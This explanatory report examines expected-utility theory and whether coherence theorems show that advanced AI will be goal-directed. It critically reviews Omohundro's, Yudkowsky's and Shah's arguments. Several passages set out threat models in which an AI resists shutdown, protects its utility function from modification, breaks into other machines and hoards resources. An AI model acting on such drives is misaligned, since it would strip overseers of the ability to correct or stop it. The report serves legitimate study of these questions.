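# Did expected-utility theory cause or correct overconfident claims about AI goals?

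## The expected-utility theorem and the argument built on it

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its central rule is to pick the option with the highest average value to the chooser, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as though following that rule. Economists use the theory to model and predict behaviour, and philosophers treat it as the orthodox account of rational choice.

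Since about 2007, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system will meet the theorem's conditions, because a system that did not would keep defeating its own purposes. They conclude that such a system will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. Critics replied in 2018 and 2023 that the mathematics does not support so strong a conclusion. Defenders have answered that they never claimed so much, or that a weaker claim still holds. Much of the dispute is about which parts of the argument follow from the theorem and which depend on other assumptions.

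### Preferences over lotteries

In this theory, a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a picnic with a 30% chance of rain. A lottery can have just one outcome, which is then certain, and an outcome can itself be another lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, as they are for a fair coin.

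An agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, firm or machine) has preferences over these lotteries. The basic relation is "at least as good as", as judged by the agent. The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X. It is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem assumes that these preferences meet four conditions, called axioms.

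Completeness holds when, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone is choosing between a bright flat far from work and a dark flat close to it. She satisfies the axiom if she prefers one or finds them equally good. She violates it if she cannot rank them, even after the landlord of the bright flat takes ten pounds off the rent. The axiom seems reasonable for similar options, such as two investment portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder pair: two more people in the world learn to read, or two more people reach the age of sixty. A reasonable person might not be able to rank these.

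The strength of the completeness axiom also depends on what a preference is. Some economists equate preference with choice, so for them the axiom holds automatically, because a person who faces two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, a person can choose one option without judging it at least as good as the other, so completeness needs an argument.

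Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone who prefers cycling to work over taking the bus, and taking the bus over driving, should prefer cycling over driving. Some people doubt this condition too, because a buyer might compare one pair of cars mainly on speed, another pair on safety and a third on looks, and the resulting preferences may violate transitivity.

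Under independence, an agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what they have in common. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any third lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad but has to order before she knows whether the kitchen will close early, in which case everyone gets a sandwich. She should still order soup, because the sandwich is equally likely whatever she orders.

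People often break this axiom without embarrassment. The best-known case is from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford entry gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain money. In the second choice, the options are $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on every other ticket. Many people take the $2,500 option. Yet the two choices differ only in the prize on tickets 35 to 100, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options. No assignment of utilities fits both answers, because taking the certain money requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and taking the $2,500 option in the second choice requires the reverse.

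The last axiom, continuity, rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad relative to the others. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a lottery between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough. Many people would accept a very small chance of death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though they say that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars.

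The theorem joins the four together. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + …

An agent has such a function if and only if it satisfies all the axioms, so breaking even one means it has none.

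### Building a utility function by hand

Suppose an agent prefers a week by the sea (A) to a weekend in the hills (B), and prefers B to staying at home (C). The ranking doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are, since the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit it as well as 100, 2 and 1. To find out, we can offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. If the lottery is almost certain to give A, the agent takes it. If it is almost certain to give C, the agent takes B. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent at some probability in between.

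Suppose that point is 70%. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The agent finds the weekend exactly as good as the lottery, so u(B) = 0.7.

We can use that number to work out how the agent should choose between lotteries it has not yet been offered. An even chance of A or B has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, while an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.80. So the agent should prefer the even chance of A or B.

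One can reach the same result without mentioning utility. The agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A (otherwise C), so by independence it is also indifferent to swapping one for the other inside the even-chance lottery. After the swap, the lottery gives a 50% chance of A directly plus half of 70%, for a total of 85%, and a 15% chance of C. The rival lottery gives an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. An agent that prefers A to C and satisfies independence prefers the larger chance of A. Expected-utility calculations keep track of swaps of this kind, and they also assume that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall odds. An agent that chose the 80% lottery would violate one of the assumptions, and no assignment of utilities could represent its preferences.

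The starting values of 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the outcomes score 5, 3.8 and 1. The two lotteries then come to 4.4 and 4.2, so the preference is unchanged. Mathematicians describe such a function as unique up to positive linear transformation, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and one agent's 0.7 is not comparable with another's.

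Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can change which option is best, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The relative sizes of the gaps therefore reflect which risks the agent will accept.

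### What the function describes

The construction above derives utilities from preferences. The weekend has a utility of 0.7 because the agent was indifferent at 70%, so it would be circular to use that utility to explain the indifference.

The VNM result is a representation theorem. It shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising a function, but it does not show whether that function causes the agent's choices. Two commuters might make identical choices, one by working out expected utilities on a spreadsheet and the other from habit and mood. If their choices obey the axioms, the same function describes both. *Decision Theory*, an entry at Encyclopedia.com, gives the usual reading that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and need not even have the concept.

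The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Lyle Zynda, separates what the theorem shows from what a stronger reading assumes. The theorem shows that an agent who satisfies the axioms can be described in terms of probabilities and utilities, which Zynda calls Representability. Concluding that the agent really has those probabilities and utilities requires a further premise, the Reality Condition, which says that any agent who fits the description really has them. Zynda and several other philosophers have objected that fitting the description is not enough. An agent that fits the expected-utility description also fits rival ones, in which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximise expected utility, and the theorem gives no reason to call the expected-utility description the true one.

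A defender can reply that having a utility function just means having preferences of the right form. That makes the Reality Condition true by definition, but it also makes it matter less. Saying that an agent has a utility function then only describes a pattern in its preferences, and someone still has to show why a description in terms of utility explains anything, or explains it better than the alternatives.

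An engineer could write a program that stores a table of utilities, predicts the results of each available action and takes the one with the highest average utility. Another program might make the same choices from a long list of fixed responses, with no table of utilities and no predictions. The VNM theorem applies equally to both. To predict how a program will behave in situations not yet observed, or after an engineer alters part of it, someone needs to know which of the two is running.

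### The money pump

The theorem does not show that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything or be exploited. To show that, decision theorists use separate money-pump arguments, which describe a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, each time by enough to pay one cent for the exchange. It starts with a cherry. A trader offers it a banana for the cherry and one cent, then an apple for the banana and one cent, then a cherry for the apple and one cent. The agent accepts all three offers, so it has a cherry again but has lost three cents. The trader can repeat these trades until the agent has no money left.

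The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this simple version has a serious flaw, because the agent treats every offer as though it were the last. If it instead knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards from the end. At the third offer it would take the cherry. So accepting the apple at the second offer means ending up with a cherry and three cents poorer, while refusing means keeping the banana at a cost of one cent. The agent prefers bananas to cherries, so it would refuse. Knowing this, it accepts only the first offer, and the money pump fails because the agent has paid just one cent for a fruit it wanted more.

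The textbook repairs the argument by arranging the offers differently. The trader first lets the agent pay one cent and leave with an apple. If the agent waits, it can leave with a free banana. If it waits again, it can choose between a free cherry and a free apple. At the last stage, the agent with circular preferences would take the cherry. At the middle stage, its real options are therefore a banana now or a cherry later, and it would take the banana. At the start, its real options are an apple for one cent or a free banana, and it pays for the apple. It has spent a cent on something it could have had free by waiting. An agent that preferred apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and apples to cherries would have waited and kept the cent.

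However small the loss, the agent knew what was coming and still chose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, almost all preferences that violate the VNM axioms lead to much the same result, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money pump for violations of each axiom.

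These arguments are not theorems, however. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, points out that one can prove the VNM theorem without any substantive assumption about agents, whereas a money pump works only if certain assumptions about the agent hold. The fruit example assumes, among other things, that the agent pays for what it prefers, knows the whole menu, and decides afresh at each stage instead of making a plan and keeping to it. An agent that planned at the outset to wait for the free apple, and kept to that plan when offered the cherry, would lose nothing, though at the last stage it would be acting against its own preference. Some of these assumptions are mild. Thornley's criticism depends on whether any money pump can force an agent to have complete preferences.

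### The argument about AI

Writers on AI risk often group the theorem and the money pump under the name "coherence theorems". *Coherence theorems*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, describes these as results showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour "must be viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". It illustrates the idea with a money pump involving pizza toppings and lists the VNM theorem as an example. The argument built on this idea has four steps.

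1. Agents that are not representable as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility.
4. So advanced AI will be goal-directed, seek resources and resist shutdown.

EJT and others call the first three steps the coherence argument. Step 4 is a further conclusion that many authors draw from it, and it is why the argument matters for safety. "Goal-directed" here has its ordinary sense of steering toward certain outcomes across varied situations, and there is no agreed formal definition.

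Authors usually present step 1 as a theorem, but only part of it is one. The VNM theorem establishes that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility must violate at least one axiom. Getting from a violated axiom to a dominated strategy requires a money-pump argument, which has its own assumptions. If that argument fails for even one of the four axioms, step 1 fails too, because an agent could violate that axiom, have no utility function, and still never lose out. Thornley argues that the money-pump argument fails for completeness.

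Step 2 is a prediction about machines. Philosophers usually take a money pump to show that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axiom in question, and they accept that a person can violate it and be irrational. Writers on AI need to show that advanced systems will in fact satisfy it. Arbital's reason is that whatever process made an AI so capable will also have removed the self-defeating behaviour that humans could notice. That is plausible, but only evidence about training, competition and design can settle it. A process that removes losses will tend to remove the ones that actually occur. An agent with circular tastes in fruit loses nothing if nobody offers it the trades that would exploit them, and it is not clear what would correct its preferences in that case.

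Step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2, provided that step 2 means the system would avoid dominated strategies in any sequence of choices it might face, including sequences it never meets. The condition is needed because step 1 is about agents that are *liable* to pursue dominated strategies, while step 2 is about what advanced AI *will* do. This reading of step 2 is much stronger than the claim that no one will see the system waste money.

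Step 4 goes beyond the mathematics. Moving from "representable as maximising a utility function" to "driven by one" requires something like the Reality Condition, which no representation theorem supplies. The axioms also constrain only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not what it prefers, so an agent that ranks its own shutdown above everything else can satisfy all four. Concluding that a system will seek resources and resist shutdown requires further premises about what it prefers and what would help it get that. Critics add that if we describe outcomes in enough detail, some utility function fits any behaviour, so step 3 could be true and still give us no way to predict how a system will act.

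The conclusion may still be true. An AI system might well pursue goals and resist shutdown because its designers built it to pursue goals or because training favoured systems that did. The error, which this report calls "the overreach", is to treat coherence theorems as enough by themselves to show that advanced AI will be a goal-directed expected-utility maximiser. People who expect dangerous goal-directed AI for other reasons don't make this error, nor do people who present the four steps as a rough guess and state the assumptions.

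The expected-utility theorem could plausibly have caused overconfident claims about AI goals, helped correct them, or done both. Readers who were impressed by the theorem's name but could not check its axioms may have taken the whole argument for mathematics, including the uncertain steps. But because the theorem is exact, it may also have let critics see which steps it did not cover, which would have been much harder if the argument had been only a vague intuition that clever machines will want things.

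## What authors claimed about AI, and how strongly

The four-step argument is a tidied version of claims several people made in talks, papers and web pages between 2007 and 2021. Their claims differed, and some included qualifications that are easy to miss. Whether any of them committed the overreach depends on their exact wording.

### Omohundro's prediction

EJT traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software. In September 2007, he gave a talk called *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, based on his 2007 paper of the same title. He said that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already begun the science needed to predict such systems, and that their theory would describe AIs much better than it describes people.

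Omohundro saw that the axioms were a weak starting point. He said it is hard to argue that a system which evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms, and easier to argue that breaking them will leave it worse off. So he rebuilt the theory around "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own perspective. In his version of the money pump, someone with circular preferences among three cities wastes time and energy driving between them, with no trader involved. He stated as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent".

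This is step 1, that agents without a utility function are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Omohundro asserted it outright and left the full argument to an appendix, which EJT found inadequate. For choices with known probabilities, Omohundro said he was simplifying a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green assumed every VNM axiom except independence, and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

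Omohundro supported step 2, that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, with the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. He said that evolution removes such flaws only in situations that arise, whereas a self-improving system "will proactively consider all possibilities" and fix a flaw before it does any harm. This answers the worry that training will correct only the flaws that have caused a system losses. However, the argument applies only to a system that can inspect and rewrite its own preferences, and that finds it worth the effort to fix a flaw it may never encounter.

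*AI prediction case study 5*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, assesses Omohundro's claim that AIs will try to become more rational. It points out that people don't often try to do this and that some deliberately avoid it. It cites the Puritan John Cotton, who thought that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. A commenter replied that such attitudes probably come from peculiarities of evolved human minds. If so, they are weak evidence about machines, but they do show that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will try to become more rational.

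Omohundro's wording varied in strength. He said in one place that removing vulnerabilities "will push" systems toward rational economic behaviour, and in another that self-improvement "causes all systems to converge" on it, whatever their original design. He also extended the prediction to all AIs, arguing that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. That reasoning is partly circular, because he was trying to show that these systems would become rational.

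Omohundro also made claims about a machine's internal design, though no representation theorem supports such claims. He said that a rational economic agent "has to have" a utility function and a probability distribution, and that it represents the two separately. The paper's abstract describes systems converging on an "architecture" derived from von Neumann's work.

He then moved to step 4, the claim that such systems will be goal-directed, seek resources and resist shutdown. He listed four "drives": to use resources efficiently, to preserve oneself, to acquire more resources and to find creative new ways of raising utility. In his example, a designer writes a chess program and finds it trying to protect itself from being shut off. He applied the drives to agents whose goals more resources would serve, and he reasoned that most agents cannot achieve their goals after being switched off. An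 agent with explicit goals that conflict with a drive does not have to follow it, though not following it has an economic cost.

Omohundro (2008) repeated the prediction in *The basic AI drives*, a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. He wrote that systems will strive to approximate rational economic behaviour, and that this will lead "almost all" of them to protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. The paper opens with the chess player again, now a robot. Omohundro wrote that "without special precautions" it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributed this to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", which assumes that the robot is driven by goals.

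### Yudkowsky's essay and dialogues

The best-known statement of the argument is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He wrote it for Arbital to explain why people use expected utility to think about good human decisions, rational agents and advanced AI. He describes a "large family of coherence theorems" that all point to the same properties, and says that no competing theory of choice has nearly as many theorems supporting it.

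Yudkowsky asserts step 1 most directly late in the essay, where he writes that failing to fit the expected-utility description "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". A much more cautious footnote describes the essay's demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and says that a mathematician would not consider them proofs.

The demonstrations usually state what the agent cares about. In one, Alice values every kind of fruit and starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, which is worse than if she had never traded. In another, a hospital administrator called Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he saves as many as his budget allows, his spending will fit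 some consistent price per life, apart from complications when an option costs more than he has left. Yudkowsky says he has not proved that Robert must want to save lives, or that Robert has any price in his head. If Robert accepts every option costing less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and is offered nothing in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well.

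Yudkowsky also hedges the essay's claims about machines. He writes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, so a real system will fall short of it. But he adds that humans might be unable to spot a powerful AI's remaining mistakes, in which case it may make sense to think of it "as if" it had coherent preferences. In his conclusion he asks what properties an advanced AI might appear to have, "by default and barring special cases" and "at least approximately", if we couldn't see it going in circles. His "interim answer" is probabilities, utility functions and expected utility. He does not argue in the essay that AI will seek resources or resist shutdown, although his reading list includes a page on strategies that capable agents tend to converge on.

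Yudkowsky used similar language in a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, and in another Arbital page, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. In 2021, in written dialogues with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put more weight on how minds work. As EJT quotes him, he wanted people to understand why "certain structures of cognition" are what make an agent good at things. He thought people who had learned utility as a formal device missed this, and he expected them to propose an equally capable agent without explicit utilities. He said his 2017 essay had not been enough to teach the point, and that readers would need to work through many exercises.

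This goes further than the 2017 essay, which disclaimed any knowledge of Robert's psychology. But Yudkowsky took the number of theorems supporting the same conclusion as a sign that utility is a fundamental concept, rather than deducing the structure of a mind from one theorem. He also relied on an understanding that he admitted he could not easily pass on.

The table compares the main statements. The quotations from Omohundro's 2008 theorem, the 2016 talk, the undated Arbital page and the dialogues are taken from short extracts in EJT, which may omit caveats made elsewhere.

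| Author and work | Year | Claim | Steps asserted | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, talk and paper | 2007 | Self-improvement "causes all systems to converge" on rational economic behaviour | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Explicit goals can override the drives, at a cost |
| Omohundro, conference paper | 2008 | A utility function can represent a system's preferences "unless the system has 'vulnerabilities'" | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 as something systems will strive for | "Without special precautions"; some exceptional systems |
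| Yudkowsky, talk | 2016 | Agents that avoid destructive behaviours "will be behaving as if" they have a utility function | 1 | "As if" |
| Yudkowsky, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* | Undated | Agents that fit no consistent utility function "will exhibit qualitatively destructive behavior" | 1; 2 and 3 in the title | "Appear" |
| Yudkowsky, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* | 2017 | Not fitting expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies" | 1; 2 and 3 tentatively | "By default and barring special cases"; "at least approximately" |
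| Yudkowsky, dialogues with Ngo | 2021 | "A plan lacking in clumsiness, is possessing of coherence" | 1, applied to plans; part of 4, about cognition | EJT quotes none |

### Whether anyone held the strong claim

Some defenders read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for it. On this reading, the theorems were never meant to show that AI will have goals. That assumption comes from elsewhere, perhaps from people wanting AI systems that can achieve things. The reading fits the hospital example, where Yudkowsky supplies Robert's goal at the start, and Omohundro's remark that making a decision requires clearly specified goals.

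The conditional reading fits other passages less well. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* ends with a question about a "sufficiently advanced machine intelligence", without specifying whether it has goals. A defender can say that "barring special cases" excludes machines without goals, but readers would have to infer that. The reading is even harder to apply to Omohundro, who said that convergence would happen "no matter what you start with" and named neural networks and theorem-provers among the starting points.

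A commenter under EJT's post objected more broadly that EJT was attacking a straw man. He was confident that almost none of the authors EJT cited believed that coherence arguments prove that every advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility. He argued that it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the VNM axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, such a system has no utility function, but the exception would hardly matter to anyone worried about its behaviour.

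EJT replied that he was disputing the weaker claim that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He argued that no theorem establishes this, and that whether such a situation ever arises is a separate question. The commenter was therefore defending authors against the charge that they asserted step 3 without exceptions, whereas EJT was accusing them of presenting step 1 as a theorem.

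The texts support EJT on step 1. Omohundro called it a theorem, and Yudkowsky wrote "always". Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that his demonstrations are not proofs, but he does not withdraw the claim, and he refers readers to "professional-grade" theorems instead. On step 3, the commenter is mostly right about Yudkowsky, who hedged it repeatedly, but Omohundro wrote "all systems", the kind of universal claim the commenter thought nobody made.

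The commenter also pointed to a caveat by Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace wrote that agents that do not maximise expected utility will make worse choices by their own standards, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". On her view, an AI might keep its inconsistencies because they never make it worse off, so step 3 becomes a tendency. The caveat does not undermine step 1, because Grace still says there are situations in which the agent would lose.

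Other commenters thought that EJT had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser formula, that an agent which is not shooting itself in the foot in some sense X can be viewed as having some coherence property Y. EJT answered that people can use the label however they like, but that for any choice of X and Y, the argument's premise is either false or too weak to support the conclusion about AI. EJT's position is stronger, because a broad family of true theorems does not help unless one of them supplies the premise the argument needs.

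In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Bales gives a more restrained account of the same literature. He reconstructs an explicit argument, "inspired by" Omohundro's two papers and Yudkowsky's essay, that we should expect artificial general intelligence to behave *as if* maximising expected utility. This is step 3 with Yudkowsky's qualification kept.

### The theorem that the central essay does not name

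Yudkowsky never mentions the VNM theorem in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He says that, as far as he understands it, the "real argument" for expected utility is statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result about decision rules, but he admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also cites Cox's theorem, which is about degrees of belief.

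A favourable review of the essay, which EJT quotes, stresses that the VNM theorem starts with known probabilities, whereas the theorems the reviewer has in mind derive them from the agent's behaviour. A critic who objects only that real agents don't start with known probabilities has therefore missed the essay's argument. EJT also considers Wald's and Cox's theorems and argues that neither establishes step 1, so changing the theorem does not save the claim.

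The essay does use part of the VNM theorem. Yudkowsky names the independence axiom and describes a money pump, based on Allais's problem, that exploits someone who violates it. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin flip will decide whether she plays, and a switch is set to give her the certain million if she does. Before the flip, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble, which gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lets her play, she now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back, so she has spent two pennies for the setting she started with. If the coin doesn't let her play, she has wasted one penny.

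Other authors did invoke VNM by name. Omohundro credited von Neumann with the treatment of objective odds, such as those on a roulette wheel, but also drew on Savage, Anscombe and Aumann for cases such as horse races, where people must form their own probabilities. He said that most real decisions are of this second kind. The Arbital page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* lists the VNM theorem first among its supporting results. Any blame for overconfidence belongs to expected-utility theory more broadly, because the most influential essay would have needed few changes if von Neumann and Morgenstern had never published their axioms.

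### How far each step was asserted

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both asserted step 1 outright and said that theorems supported it. They differed on steps 2 and 3. Omohundro predicted that self-improvement would make all systems rational economic agents, while Yudkowsky offered expected utility as a default, approximate description of how an advanced AI would look from outside.

Omohundro also asserted step 4, but he added premises about what most agents want and what would help them get it. Yudkowsky only implied it in his 2017 essay, by placing the mathematics in an introduction to advanced AI and pointing readers to material on convergent strategies. In his 2021 remarks about cognition, he came closer to asserting that capable agents have something like utility inside them, though he presented this as an insight that takes practice to acquire.

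None of these passages states the overreaching claim in full. Omohundro came closest by presenting a theorem, a universal convergence claim and a list of drives as one continuous argument. To get the full claim from Yudkowsky, readers had to treat step 1 as proved and drop "as if" and "by default". At least one later post nearly stated it in full. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, which EJT also quotes, says that coherence results support the view that "utility maximizers are inevitable".

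## Why a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

If the first three steps of the argument succeed, anyone can represent an advanced AI as maximising expected utility. Step 4 adds that the AI will be goal-directed, seek resources and resist shutdown. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed this step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He accepted that a very capable agent will probably look coherent to people, because it could spot any failure they could. But he argued that an agent can do anything at all and still look coherent in this sense.

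Shah argued only against the claim that intelligence guarantees goal-directed AI. Some people instead expect goal-directed AI because they think engineers will want to build it. A year later Shah wrote that he too thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, but that the theorems gave no support to that expectation.

### A score for doing what the agent does anyway

A history, in Shah's argument, is everything an agent has observed and done up to some point. A policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history. Take any policy, however odd, and score histories as follows:

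U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy always produces a history that scores 1, because the policy specifies a response to every event, including unexpected ones. No history scores more than 1, so no other policy can have a higher expected utility, whatever probabilities we give to events. The agent therefore maximises the expected value of U.

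Shah awarded a point for each action that matched the policy instead of scoring the whole history. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction noticed that Shah's method can fail if the machine can switch off. Suppose the policy's first action leads to the machine switching off after two steps, with two points. If the machine departed from the policy once and then returned to it, it might run for ten steps and collect nine points, so following the policy would not maximise the score. Scoring the whole history avoids this problem because a single departure loses the whole score. Shah replied that he had been assuming an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.

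### A robot that only twitches

Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches. If it can either twitch or keep still each second and runs for three seconds, there are eight possible sequences of actions. A utility function can assign 1 to "twitch, twitch, twitch" and 0 to the other seven, so the robot gets the highest score available.

The same utility function still fits the robot's behaviour when there is uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone kicks the robot after the first second. It twitches either way, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, the highest possible score. A more delicate robot that freezes when kicked would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so freezing is a mistake under this utility function.

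Few people would say that the twitching robot has a goal. A random number generator drives its motors, and if it breaks down, it stops. A utility function that assigns 1 to its breaking down at exactly that moment fits the breakdown as well as the twitching. A robot that *wants* to twitch as much as possible is easy to confuse with this one, because the two might behave identically until someone tried to switch them off. Shah agreed that a superintelligent robot that wanted to twitch would be a threat, since it might gather resources to keep itself twitching, which the random one won't do.

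Shah's two other examples were an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and an agent that follows a randomly chosen policy. There is no particular way to exploit either agent. It is hard even to say what exploiting them would mean, because they don't seem to want anything a trader could take away.

According to Shah, limiting the argument about AI to intelligent machines would not exclude such cases. A machine could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, and still choose its actions without consulting the model. He agreed that nobody would build this machine, but an argument that relies on what people would build no longer rests on the theorem alone.

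For the same reason, a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic, though people often say it would be. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and a designer mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for functions that misstate some broad aim, such as what makes a human life go well, but those are a small and unusual part of all possible utility functions. Shah did expect a system that stores and maximises an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

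In a later comment he argued that the theorem adds little to the case that advanced AI is dangerous, using the example of a universe without chance and an AI that can predict it perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too. But most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, which such an AI never needs. That leaves roughly the requirement that its preferences be transitive, and it would be very surprising if one could deduce a threat to humanity from that.

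### Snapshots and whole histories

The construction works because the theorem doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. Shah used entire histories as outcomes. If outcomes are instead states of the world at a single moment, a utility function can no longer reward an action just for being the one the agent took.

The agent with circular tastes in fruit might start with a cherry and ten cents, then pay three cents over three trades to get the cherry back. If it likes money and cares only about what it holds at the end, it has done badly, because it has a cherry and seven cents when it could have had a cherry and ten. If it cares about histories, its favourite might be the one in which it makes exactly those three trades, and then it has done as well as possible. Such a preference is sometimes plausible. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly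 home. The traveller ends up where she began with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Philosophers call this move fine individuation, because it treats options that differ only slightly as distinct. The banana that the agent accepted in its first trade and the banana that it gave up in its second were available at different times and alongside different alternatives, so they can count as different options. If we allow this without limit, we can never show that an agent has circular preferences just by watching it. With a person, we can ask whether she cared about those differences.

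Shah pointed out that utility functions defined only over states can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI will have one. Two chess games can end in the same position even if a player cheated in only one of them, and someone might reasonably care which game it was. We could add a record of the cheating to the final state. But if the state records everything that happened, it amounts to a history, and a utility function over states can again fit any behaviour.

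*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, examined the disagreement. Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, but he stood by his overall argument.

### A theorem about final states

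John Wentworth and David Lorell's 2024 post, *A simple toy coherence theorem*, shows what the restriction to states can achieve. It describes an agent that moves through a series of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and utility depends only on the state at a fixed final time.

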